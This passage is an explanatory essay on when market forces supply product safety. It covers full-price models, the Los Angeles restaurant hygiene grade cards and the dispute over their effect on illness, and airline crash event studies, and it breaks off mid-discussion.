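# When Markets Supply Product Safety Without Regulation

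## How buyers' choices can pay for safety, and the six conditions this requires

The economics of product safety studies how much care sellers take to keep their products from hurting people, and why. Sellers face three kinds of pressure. Market forces are the gains or losses in sales, price and future custom that depend on how safe buyers think a product is. Regulation means safety or disclosure rules that a public body sets in advance, such as a strength standard for tyres. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which a court enforces when a victim sues. Much of the theory is about when market forces would make products safe enough without regulation or liability.

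A product is "safe enough" here when it is what economists call optimally safe: another dollar spent on precaution would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). Some accidents still happen at that point, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause.

Buyers sometimes pay for safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the law professors Polinsky and Shavell cite two examples. Volvo has charged a premium for cars that did well in crash tests, and Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in significant part because it fitted parachutes that lower the whole plane to the ground.

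### Search, experience and credence goods

Whether buyers' choices reward safety depends heavily on when buyers can judge a product's quality. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, whose quality buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they discover in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because an owner whose engine runs again still cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative, which suggests that patients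 who could judge the advice accepted less of it.

One product can have qualities of all three types. A buyer can see the guard on a power saw in the shop and will notice a weak switch within a month, but toxic dust may cause harm decades later without anyone making the connection. Rare harm is as hard to learn from as delayed harm. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld 1997) gives the example of a defect that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Almost no owner of either the better or the worse product will have an accident, and the few who are hurt cannot tell a bad product from bad luck. So much of product safety is a credence quality in practice, even when the accident itself is unmistakable.

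### The full price

Suppose, though, that buyers know everything. Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that demand for a risky product depends on its full price, which is the purchase price plus the harm a buyer expects to suffer from the product. In Geistfeld's notation:

*P* = *p* + *s* + *r*(*s*)*L*

Here *p* is the cost of making one unit with no safety spending, *s* is the safety spending per unit, and *L* is the loss from an injury, in money. The probability of injury, *r*(*s*), falls as *s* rises, but by less and less. Competition pushes the purchase price down to *p* + *s*. Buyers also bear the expected loss from injury, *r*(*s*)*L*, and know it, so a seller who could lower the total of price and expected loss but doesn't will lose the sale to one who does. Sellers therefore raise *s* to the optimal level, where the last dollar spent cuts expected harm by exactly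 one dollar, without any involvement by courts or inspectors.

If the seller is liable for every injury, it must charge *p* + *s* + *r*(*s*)*L* to break even. This is the same full price as before, and the same *s* minimizes it, so liability adds no safety. The buyer pays for accidents through the purchase price instead of after an injury.

When buyers are already informed, strict liability does more harm than good once legal fees are counted. Daughety and Reinganum (2010) add litigation costs to the model in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*. A seller under strict liability, which must pay for accidents however careful it was, takes slightly more care than it would without these costs, because preventing an accident also prevents a lawsuit. But the product costs more, fewer people buy it, and the lawsuits produce nothing that informed buyers had not already obtained. Polinsky and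 Shavell report that for each dollar a victim receives through the American product liability system, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

Daughety and Reinganum state the conditions the benchmark requires. Buyers can observe the seller's care before they purchase, and a court can verify it later. The seller and buyer have the same information about the probability and size of the harm. The seller learns nothing privately between the sale and the accident. The cost of care rises in proportion to output, and harm rises in proportion to use. The victims are buyers, and firms can pay their debts.

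### A $50 tool

In this illustrative example, a tool costs $50 to make and sells at cost. It has a 2% chance of injuring someone over its life, and the injury would cost $1,000. A guard costing $6 halves the risk.

| Situation | Total without the guard | Total with the guard | Does the guard survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers see the whole risk and bear it | $50 + $20 = $70 | $56 + $10 = $66 | Yes |
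| Buyers perceive half the risk | $50 + $10 = $60 | $56 + $5 = $61 | No |
| Half the harm falls on strangers | $50 + $10 = $60 | $56 + $5 = $61 | No |
| The seller is fully liable but can pay only $500 per injury | $50 + $10 = $60 | $56 + $5 = $61 | No |

In the first row, buyers choose the guard because they pay $6 more to avoid $10 of expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell use the same reasoning for a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of losses. In each of the other rows, the true total is still $70 without the guard and $66 with it, so leaving it off wastes $4 on every tool. These rows differ from the first in how much of the harm the person choosing takes into account.

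The guard prevents $10 of harm for $6, so the chooser will want it only if they count at least 60% of that harm. Partial failures multiply, so two that would each leave the guard worth buying can together rule it out. Buyers who perceive 80% of the risk and bear all of the loss would still want the guard, as would buyers who perceive all of the risk and bear 70% of the loss. Buyers who perceive 80% of the risk and bear 70% of the loss count only 56% of the harm, so they would not buy it.

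In the last row, a liable seller with only $500 in assets leaves off a $6 guard because it would save just $5 in expected damages. But fully informed buyers would count the $500 of any injury that the seller could not pay, so they would compare a full cost of $70 without the guard to $66 with it, and choose the guard. A seller's lack of assets therefore makes products less safe when the victims are people other than the buyers, or when buyers have misjudged the danger.

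Insurance can affect the buyer's choice in the same way as the stranger did. Geistfeld observes that health insurers usually do not adjust premiums to the products their customers buy. If an insurer pays half the hospital bill regardless of which tool the buyer chose, a perfectly informed buyer again compares $60 with $61. If insurance covers the whole loss, the buyer has no reason to pay for any safety.

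Underestimating risk also leads people to buy too much. Someone who values the tool at $65 will buy it if they think its full price is $60, even though the true full price is $70. Miceli, Rabon and Segerson (2012), in *Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks*, show that a regulator who cannot correct the misperception should set a stricter standard than would otherwise be optimal. Strict liability deals with both errors by including the cost of the harm in the purchase price. The two tools then sell for $70 and $66, and a buyer who knows nothing about injuries picks the cheaper and safer one. But where some people are much more prone to injury than others, full compensation removes the more injury-prone people's reason to avoid the product. Miceli and colleagues conclude that regulation does better where buyers perceive risks fairly accurately, and liability does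 better where they do not.

### From lemons to misperceived risk

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what happens when buyers cannot tell one item from another. Owners of used cars know the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner will sell at any price that at least matches the car's quality, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, only cars of quality *p* or less are for sale, so the average quality is *p*/2 and buyers will pay at most three quarters of *p*. Because this is true at every price, no car is sold, even though buyers value each one more than its owner does.

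For safety, the outcome is less dramatic because trade usually continues. If the tool's guard is inside the casing, where buyers cannot see it, the $56 tool looks just like the $50 one. Nobody pays the extra $6, so sellers leave the guard out. Daughety and Reinganum show formally that the seller takes the least care it can and that buyers correctly expect this. Buyers know they face a full price of $70 and would rather pay $66, but they have no way to do so.

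The US National Commission on Product Safety reported that Americans faced many unreasonably hazardous products, and some people believed that shifting accident costs to sellers would discourage the worst of them. Oi's article replied that economic theory does not support this conclusion, and that under fairly plausible conditions the shift could increase output of the riskier grades. Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, objected that safety is a problem only when buyers' information is inadequate, so policy advice from a model that assumes full information is suspect. Oi (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety: A Rejoinder*, answered that the proper goal was still to minimize the sum of accident and prevention costs. Both points are valid, but the later literature followed Goldberg in making information its main subject. For instance, Epple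 and Raviv (1978), in *Product Safety*, found that buyers' knowledge has a major effect on how safe products are.

Michael Spence gave the information problem its standard form in 1977. In Geistfeld's account, sellers facing imperfectly informed buyers invest in safety until the last dollar reduces the harm that buyers *estimate* by one dollar. Buyers' errors about how much a precaution reduces the risk therefore matter more than their errors about the risk itself. Suppose a buyer puts the tool's risk at 4%, twice the true figure, but believes the guard would reduce it only to 3.5%. That buyer compares $90 without the guard to $91 with it, and doesn't buy the guard. Buyers who overestimate a guard's benefit will get more safety than is worthwhile for them, but Geistfeld doubts that this problem justifies a regulatory system.

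It is less settled whether people underestimate product risks. Geistfeld describes how, from the same psychological research, Alan Schwartz concluded that consumers tend to overestimate risks while Howard Latin concluded that they usually underestimate them. Both agreed that people overestimate risks that someone has brought to their attention. But Latin argued that most product risks never come to people's attention, because most people use most products for years without injury. Geistfeld finds this argument persuasive.

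Steven Shavell's work from the 1980s on, much of it about when courts or regulators are better at controlling accidents, helped make these models the field's common framework. In 2010, he and Polinsky used that framework to argue that market forces and regulation already provide most of the incentive to make widely sold products safe. They reasoned that a fault in a popular drug or car attracts reporters and regulators, while a fault in a local manufacturer's space heater may attract neither. They also argued that the market response weakens when losses are small or infrequent, hard to trace to a product, delayed by many years, or hidden. They saw no market penalty when a firm injures people who are not its customers, as in an oil spill.

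### The six conditions

Put together, these arguments yield six conditions, each of which protects an assumption in the benchmark.

1. Buyers can see the danger (observability). This protects the assumption that the harm buyers count is the harm they face, and that they credit a precaution with what it really does.
2. Buyers or investigators can trace a harm to the seller whose product caused it (attribution). Otherwise one firm's accidents reduce demand for the whole trade. Akerlof noted the mirror image: where buyers judge by an average, the return on good quality goes mostly to the group and hardly at all to the seller who paid for it.
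3. The seller needs future custom (repeat purchase). Where buyers learn only after paying, this protects the assumption that skimping costs the seller something. Later sales must carry a margin large enough to be worth more than cheating once.
4. Harm shows soon (short latency). Buyers must learn of the danger while they can still take their money elsewhere, and while the seller is still there to lose it.
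5. Harm falls mainly on buyers, with little third-party harm. This protects the assumption that the loss in the buyers' sum is the whole loss.
6. The seller can pay for the harm, or in legal language is not judgment-proof. This protects the assumption that a liable seller counts every dollar of loss.

Not every safety feature requires all six conditions. Observability and the absence of third-party harm are enough for a guard that buyers can see and whose effect they understand. Buyers pay for the guard when they buy the product, so a seller who will never see them again has as much reason to fit it as one who depends on repeat business. Attribution, repeat purchase and short latency matter when buyers have to learn from accidents, their own or other people's. Ability to pay is a condition for liability rather than for market forces in the strict sense. It is included because liability is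 the usual backstop when buyers have misjudged a danger or when the harm falls on somebody else.

The observability condition can be met even if only some buyers study the product. If enough shoppers are well informed, sellers compete for their custom and careless buyers benefit too. Sellers may also volunteer the facts. In the simplest theory, the safest seller discloses its record, the next safest discloses so that buyers don't take it for something worse, and so on until buyers infer that any seller who stays silent has the worst record. A full warranty can also indicate safety, since a seller of dangerous goods could not afford to honour one. Given all this, Geistfeld calls it puzzling that sellers disclose so little about risk. One explanation is that buyers overreact to any mention of danger, so an honest maker of a fairly safe product frightens off its own customers. Another is that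 disclosure costs money, and Daughety and Reinganum describe models in which only the safer sellers find it worth the cost.

### Marginal buyers and market power

So far, all buyers have been alike and all sellers have had competitors. Removing only the competitors changes little. Suppose one firm makes the tool and all buyers value it at $90, injuries aside. They will pay $70 without the guard, which leaves the firm a margin of $20, and $80 with it, which leaves a margin of $24. The monopolist therefore fits the guard and keeps the gain. Geistfeld makes the general point that selling informed buyers an optimally safe product at a higher price is more profitable than selling them a dangerous one.

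When buyers differ, a seller with market power designs for the marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to buy, because that buyer's willingness to pay limits the price. Spence made this point about quality in general in 1975, and Hua and Spier's *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (2019) applies it to accidents.

Suppose half the tool's potential buyers are occasional users, who have a 1% risk of injury and value the tool at $80, and half are heavy users, who have a 3% risk and value it at $105. The average risk is still 2%. The guard is worth $5 to an occasional user and $15 to a heavy one, so it is worth $10 on average and costs $6. Suppose also that a single firm sells one model at one price. Without the guard, it can charge $70 and still keep the occasional users, for a margin of $20 per tool. With the guard, it can charge them only $75 and the tool costs $56, so the margin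 drops to $19. For each pair of potential buyers, one of each type, selling a guarded tool only to the heavy user at $90 would earn $34, compared with $40 from selling an unguarded tool to both. The firm therefore leaves the guard off, even though every buyer understands the risk perfectly.

Competing sellers would have sold both versions at cost, and each group would have bought the right one. A monopolist able to offer a second, guarded model at just under $85 would also have solved the problem in this case. But Hua and Spier find that the argument for legal intervention still holds in their model when the firm can sell several versions with different contracts.

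Hua and Spier also show that a firm can supply too much safety. This happens when the people most prone to accidents are the least keen on the product, because they are then the marginal buyers. The firm can correct this by promising in the contract to compensate buyers for injuries. The promise works as a discount for those reluctant customers, and the firm then invests efficiently in safety. When heavy users are the keenest buyers, the same promise would give a discount to the people willing to pay most, so the firm disclaims responsibility and safety stays too low. Their examples include all-terrain vehicles, which are associated with about 100,000 emergency-room injuries and more than 600 deaths a year in the United States, where two makers had over 60% of sales.

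Market power also matters when harm accumulates. If total harm grows with the square of consumption, as it might for some toxic chemicals, the last unit someone consumes adds twice the average harm. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) shows that a monopolist free of liability then takes more care than is optimal at any given level of output, because its price depends on what buyers will pay for that last, most harmful unit. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1982) studies buyers who underestimate their losses. Under strict liability, a firm with market power chooses the right accident risk but sells too little. If its market power is great enough, a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only when it took too little care, does better. Under that rule, buyers bear a risk they underestimate, so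 they buy more, which offsets the firm's restriction of supply.

Geistfeld considered this a difficult empirical question and thought antitrust law would be the better remedy if the problem exists. Hua and Spier's model makes his position harder to accept for products that have a few dominant makers and very uneven use.

### Why real cases never isolate one condition

Actual products tend to meet or fail several of the conditions together, although theorists can relax them one at a time. A harm that takes decades to appear is usually also hard to trace, and the firm responsible may have closed. A large company with many product lines has a reputation to protect and generally has assets that a court could seize, so either concern for its reputation or the threat of liability could explain its good behaviour.

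The three kinds of pressure also reinforce each other. Buyers can believe a seller's safety claims partly because fraud is illegal, and some of the crash-test results they consult come from a federal agency. A lawsuit may alert newspapers and regulators to a drug's side effects that they would otherwise have missed. Electronic stability control, which keeps cars from skidding, shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Polinsky and Shavell attribute its spread partly to market demand, since carmakers were installing it before the law required them to, but a federal mandate for 2012 was already on the way.

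Accident statistics do not easily separate these influences. Polinsky and Shavell cite George Priest, who found that the large expansion of product liability in the 1970s and 1980s had no discernible effect on American accident rates. They also cite research on small aircraft, whose makers' liability and defence costs rose about ninefold over the same period without any fall in fatal accidents that could be linked to the rise. They take this as a sign that market forces and regulation had already secured most of the available safety. The figures fit that reading, but they would fit equally well if regulation had produced nearly all of that safety and buyers almost none. Priest's data also covered general categories of accident, many of which had nothing to do with defective products.

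Experimenters can test these conditions by adding or removing them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants trade as customers and expert sellers under sixteen combinations of rules. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to how well the market worked. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied less than the customer needed. Liability made a large difference. In an earlier experiment on experience goods, whose quality customers could judge after buying, Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran found that reputation did help, as one would expect from the distinction between experience and credence goods. However, liability in the larger experiment made it impossible for sellers to supply inadequate quality, which no court can guarantee.

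## Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles and what buyers can see

Diners rarely see the kitchen their food comes from, and someone who falls ill two days later can seldom tell which meal caused it. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began posting the results of its hygiene inspections in restaurant windows, though the inspections themselves changed little. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Their results became the standard evidence that sellers make a product safer once buyers can see the risk, although the most famous of those results has not held up well.

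### Reputation before the cards

The county's health department inspected restaurants about twice a year, on random dates, and scored each visit out of 100. An inspector took off five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. The department did not publish the scores. Customers could ask a restaurant for its latest report, but hardly anyone did.

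Inspectors had little power of their own. Jin and Leslie (2005) explain in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards* that there were no fines. The department closed a restaurant only for a severe problem, such as an infestation, or after two consecutive scores below 60, and let it reopen once the owner had fixed the problem.

In 2003 Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that, before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Their estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable response that they missed unlikely. But they compared each restaurant with itself over time, so a restaurant that had always been clean might still have earned more because of it.

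Even so, about a quarter of restaurants were already clean enough to earn an A before grade cards were introduced. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie asked whether reputation was the reason. They looked first at chains. A customer who has a bad experience at one branch may avoid the others, so a chain has more to lose from a dirty kitchen than an independent restaurant. Before the cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independents of similar type in the same city.

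The owner of a franchised branch keeps its profits but bears only part of the damage if poor hygiene hurts the chain's reputation, and so has a reason to skimp on hygiene. Franchised branches scored 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones on average. At Burger King the gap was 4.9 points, and it shrank to 0.1 after the grade cards went up. But McDonald's franchisees scored slightly better than the company's own branches, and at Taco Bell there was no difference, so the free-riding was small overall and varied by chain.

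Jin and Leslie estimate that reputation improved hygiene at chain restaurants about 70% as much as grade cards later improved it at independents. That is a large effect, but only 11% of the county's restaurants belonged to chains.

The evidence is mixed on whether restaurants were dirtier where they depended on tourists, who will not be back. Jin and Leslie wrote in 2005 that they were, but in the 2009 paper's direct tests, hygiene scores were lower in areas with many recreation workers and higher in areas with many hotel workers, though both were meant to indicate tourism. Scores were also slightly lower in areas with more white-collar workers, who might be regular lunch customers and so should have raised scores.

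The better evidence on local reputation is indirect. The ranking of areas by average score barely changed between 1995–96 and 1996–97, then changed a great deal after the cards were introduced. Jin and Leslie infer that diners in some areas had known more about their restaurants than diners elsewhere, and that the cards removed the difference. This inference holds only if the cards changed nothing except what diners knew. The ranking would also have changed if inspectors had become more lenient in some districts than in others.

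### What the cards did to revenue and scores

Over three evenings in November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors issued one after every inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a restaurant below 70 got a card showing its numerical score. Each of the county's 88 self-governing cities could decide whether to require restaurants to post their cards. By the end of 1998, cities with about 80% of the restaurants had done so. Elsewhere, owners received the same card but did not have to display it.

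Mandatory disclosure, a rule that makes sellers reveal facts about their product, is usually hard to study because sellers anticipate it. In Los Angeles, only two months passed between the broadcast and the first cards, and because inspectors came on random dates, some restaurants received a card months before others. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare restaurants that had a card with those still waiting for one. They matched the inspections to confidential sales-tax records, which gave them quarterly revenue for thousands of restaurants.

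Where posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants, compared with having no card. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year, about $13,000 more than a B. A restaurant with a C lost little of its existing revenue, but mainly missed the growth that an A would have brought.

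The grade cards were regulation, but the penalty for a poor grade came from the market. Inspectors still could not fine anyone for a dirty kitchen, but diners could now see the grade and go elsewhere. Diners could hardly have gathered this information themselves, since it came from inspectors with a legal right to enter kitchens. The county was already paying for those inspections, so the cards added almost nothing to its costs.

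Liability probably added little pressure, because a diner who cannot prove which meal caused an illness has a weak case in court. The health department in King County, which includes Seattle, received 3,280 complaints about restaurants and other food businesses from 2011 to 2016, and laboratory tests confirmed a link to a restaurant in only 21 of them (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, 2020).

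The cities that let owners decide whether to post their grades provide a rough test of the theory that buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. In those cities an A raised revenue by 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or a C did not do significantly worse. Diners evidently did not assume the worst, so a restaurant with a B could withhold its grade and be taken for one with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, so people took a missing card to mean that the restaurant hadn't been inspected yet.

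Prices may have fallen as well. An index of restaurant prices for Los Angeles and two neighbouring counties dropped by about 1% relative to other American cities, though this is weak evidence about a policy in only one of the three counties. One explanation for the drop is that the cards made people more willing to try unfamiliar restaurants, which increased competition.

Inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to post grade cards, and by 3.25 points where posting was voluntary. Before the cards, restaurants averaged about 75 in lower-income areas and about 79 in higher-income areas. Afterwards, both groups averaged about 90.

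The estimates for scores are less reliable than those for revenue. Every restaurant inspected after 16 January received a card, so there was no group without cards to compare scores with. The county also changed its scoring rules in July 1997 and again in March 1998, and Jin and Leslie had to estimate the effect of each change separately. Scores had dipped after the television report, presumably because inspectors had become stricter, and part of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

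A more serious problem was that inspectors decided the scores and now knew that a low one would cost the owner money. If they had become more generous, scores would have risen without any kitchen becoming cleaner.

### Whether fewer people fell ill

Jin and Leslie found in hospital records that admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions in Los Angeles for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9%. Using the rest of the state and the other disorders as comparison groups, they estimated that compulsory cards had reduced food-related admissions by about 20%. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year, so the 13.3% fall amounted to fewer than 60 patients.

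Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the finding appeared. Officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three came to question the finding while planning a trial of restaurant grades in King County. They had assumed that a 20% effect was realistic, but hospital admissions varied too much from year to year to detect one, and they wondered how anyone had detected it in Los Angeles.

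Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained the same records for 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state, which far outnumber admissions. In the longer series, food-related admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994, the year before Jin and Leslie's data began, and had been falling for more than three years when restaurants posted the first grade cards.

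The peak came from one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. Contaminated eggs, most of them apparently from one large ranch, had made people ill across southern California, while northern counties saw no overall increase. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and cases fell. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California therefore meant comparing an area recovering from an epidemic with many places that had never had one.

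Orange County, next door to Los Angeles, had the outbreak too but never introduced grades. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in each county:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year the cards arrived, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in Orange County.

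Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, checking for an effect where there could not be one. They applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced the cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. The model estimated a fall of 24% to 27% in food-related admissions, the same range as for Los Angeles.

Their last objection was that Jin and Leslie's model left out a term needed for a full comparison of this kind, called a triple difference. A triple difference takes the change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere, then subtracts the same difference for other digestive disorders. This requires a separate trend for each type of illness in each place, but without the missing term, the model gave both types of illness the same trend in the comparison area.

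Food-related admissions fell by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles and in the other southern counties, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both, so the cards appear to have made no difference. But leaving out the term that allows the two kinds of admissions separate trends gives the southern counties a single average decline of about 5%. Compared with that decline, food-related admissions in Los Angeles seem to have dropped by an extra 14% and other digestive admissions to have risen by an extra 15%. Together these make an apparent effect of about 24%, which disappears when the model includes the missing term.

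The missing term alone does not overturn the original result. When Ho and colleagues restored it but kept the rest of California as the comparison and 1995–1999 as the period, they still found a fall of about 18% where posting was compulsory. The outbreak was the main problem. When they also included campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that Jin and Leslie had left out, salmonella made up a smaller share of the total and the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero.

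Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that this might be because the Los Angeles cards had also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. They accepted that results that included the missing term were "more trustworthy".

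Handan-Nader and Ho's (2019) rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, added just two earlier years, 1993 and 1994, to the tests in the reply. With those years included, admissions in Los Angeles and northern California followed different trends even before the cards, so the north was not a fair comparison. The southern counties had trends similar to Los Angeles's before the cards, and a comparison with them showed no visible effect of the cards.

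They also found it implausible that the benefits had spread from Los Angeles to the rest of Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. If the benefits had spread, they should have been largest in Los Angeles and arrived later elsewhere, but the apparent effect was equally large everywhere from the first quarter of 1998. Such a spread would also have undermined the original study, which depended on comparing neighbouring areas.

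The eggs are a much better explanation than the idea that benefits spread from Los Angeles, because they account for where cases fell and why the fall began in 1994, while the spread of benefits accounts for neither. The cards could still have prevented some illness. Even in the comparison with the southern counties, the margin of error is close to 20% in either direction, so a modest benefit could go undetected.

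The revenue and score results still hold. Diners responded to the grades, and scores rose. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine these results and say they have no evidence against them. But the hospital figures had been the main evidence from outside the inspectors' own records that kitchens were cleaner. Without those figures, it is much less clear what the higher scores meant.

The 2017 King County trial was better able to test this. Handan-Nader and colleagues divided the county into four areas with similar histories of foodborne illness and randomised the order in which the areas received placards. A separate team, trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, observed kitchens over 18 months without grading them or issuing reports. The placards had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or the way restaurants handled food. The only encouraging sign was that more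 people may have reported suspected food poisoning.

Handan-Nader and Ho estimate that the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in illness. It could easily have missed a smaller reduction, or one that took years to develop, since the whole county had placards by the end of 2017. King County also based each grade on a restaurant's last four inspections. This made the grade more reliable, but an owner who cleaned up would have waited longer for a better placard, which may have weakened the incentive to improve.

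### Grade inflation

Restaurant scores in Los Angeles showed that inspectors changed their behaviour after grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was a smooth curve. Afterwards it had a tall spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A, a dip at 89, and a smaller spike at 80, the lowest score that earned a B.

Jin and Leslie thought this probably happened because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was about to miss an A. Inspectors told them that restaurant managers now pressured inspectors much more than before, sometimes by accusing them of discrimination. Restaurants could also have caused it by cleaning just enough to score 90, since a 97 earns the same A, but few owners could predict their score to within a point, and Jin and Leslie found this explanation far less plausible.

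Raising an 89 to a 90 does little harm in itself, but the spike can't show whether inspectors were also raising 85s to 91s. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants scored above 90. When most restaurants have an A, the grade no longer helps diners choose between them, and owners who already have one gain nothing by improving.

Generous marking could also explain part of the 2009 evidence on reputation. If inspectors raise most scores into the 90s, the gaps between chains and independents, or between franchised and company-owned branches, will shrink even if hygiene hasn't changed. The gaps from before the grade cards are more reliable evidence, because inspectors had less reason to mark generously when customers wouldn't see the score.

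Before the trial, King County's managers worried that inspectors would become reluctant to cite violations. Handan-Nader and colleagues found signs that inspectors did cite fewer critical violations for the same kitchen practices once grades were public, even though the department had trained them to mark more consistently and adjusted its grades for differences in strictness between areas. In New York, Daniel Ho had earlier concluded that inspectors differed so much that the city's grades were unreliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

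Even an accurate grade describes only the day of the inspection. Before restaurants posted grade cards, two inspections of the same Los Angeles restaurant differed by 8.8 points on average, almost a full grade, compared with 13.5 points for two restaurants picked at random. A card therefore helped diners compare restaurants but was only a rough guide to how clean the kitchen was on the night they ate there.

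Printing the numeric score beside the letter grade would make a single point matter less, but it wouldn't correct for an inspector who marks every restaurant generously. Jin and Leslie noted in 2005 that some North Carolina counties printed both, though they knew of no study of the results.

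## Air crashes, tainted milk and DES, and whether harm can be traced to a seller

Air travel meets the attribution condition about as well as any trade does, because everyone knows which airline was flying a plane that crashed, and official investigators work out why it went down. Someone with food poisoning, by contrast, can rarely tell which restaurant caused it. Chinese dairies met the condition less well than airlines in 2008. Inspectors identified the firms whose milk contained a toxic chemical, but foreign customers also stopped buying from many of the others. Attribution was worst for women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. They knew the drug had injured them, but usually not which of about 200 companies had made it.

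### Crashes that were the airline's fault

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates air crashes. Its report *Crash of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701* (2007) identifies the aircraft by its registration number and traces the accident to the pilots, who stalled the plane. Both engines then cut out and would not restart.

Economists have used crashes to test whether investors expect a careless airline to lose money. Their event studies measure how much an airline's share price moves, relative to the market, when news of a crash breaks. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so the fall in the airline's market value is an estimate of what the crash will cost it in future. Rose (1991) reviewed these studies in *Fear of Flying?* and converted their results to 1990 dollars.

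Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, studied 56 crashes between 1964 and 1987. They attributed 34 to pilot error and classed the airline as not at fault in the other 22. After a pilot-error crash, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day and 2.3% over two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. After the other crashes, shares fell about half as much, and the estimates were so imprecise that Mitchell and Maloney concluded investors did not penalise a blameless airline. Rose pointed out that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either, so investors may have treated both kinds of crash alike.

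The timing of investigations could explain why the contrast is weak. The Pinnacle crash happened in October 2004, and the NTSB adopted its report in January 2007. In the first two days after a crash, investors can judge who was at fault only from early news and guesswork.

Insurers have more time to find out whether the airline was at fault. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that in the five years after an at-fault crash, an airline paid extra liability premiums equal to about 90% of its annual premium before the crash. With higher premiums for insuring the aircraft, the total was about $10 million, or between a third and a half of the fall in the airline's value. Because insurance covered most of the direct cost of the crash, the rest of the fall may reflect investors' expectation that the airline would lose passengers.

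Airlines pay liability premiums because courts make them compensate victims, so most of the insurance part of the penalty comes from liability. Only the loss of passengers would be a market force in the strict sense, and Mitchell and Maloney's figures give only an upper limit on that loss.

### Passengers before and after deregulation

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) tested directly whether airlines lost passengers after crashes, and also measured the effect on share prices. In the 62 fatal accidents in their sample with passengers on board, between 1962 and 1985, the airline lost an average of 1.3% of its market value on the first day and 1.5% over two days, or about $12 million. They considered this loss quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's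 stock didn't* (2025) reports that Lufthansa set aside $300 million for liabilities after a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings jet in 2015, killing all 150 people on board. That is more than ten times the average loss in market value, even after adjusting for inflation.

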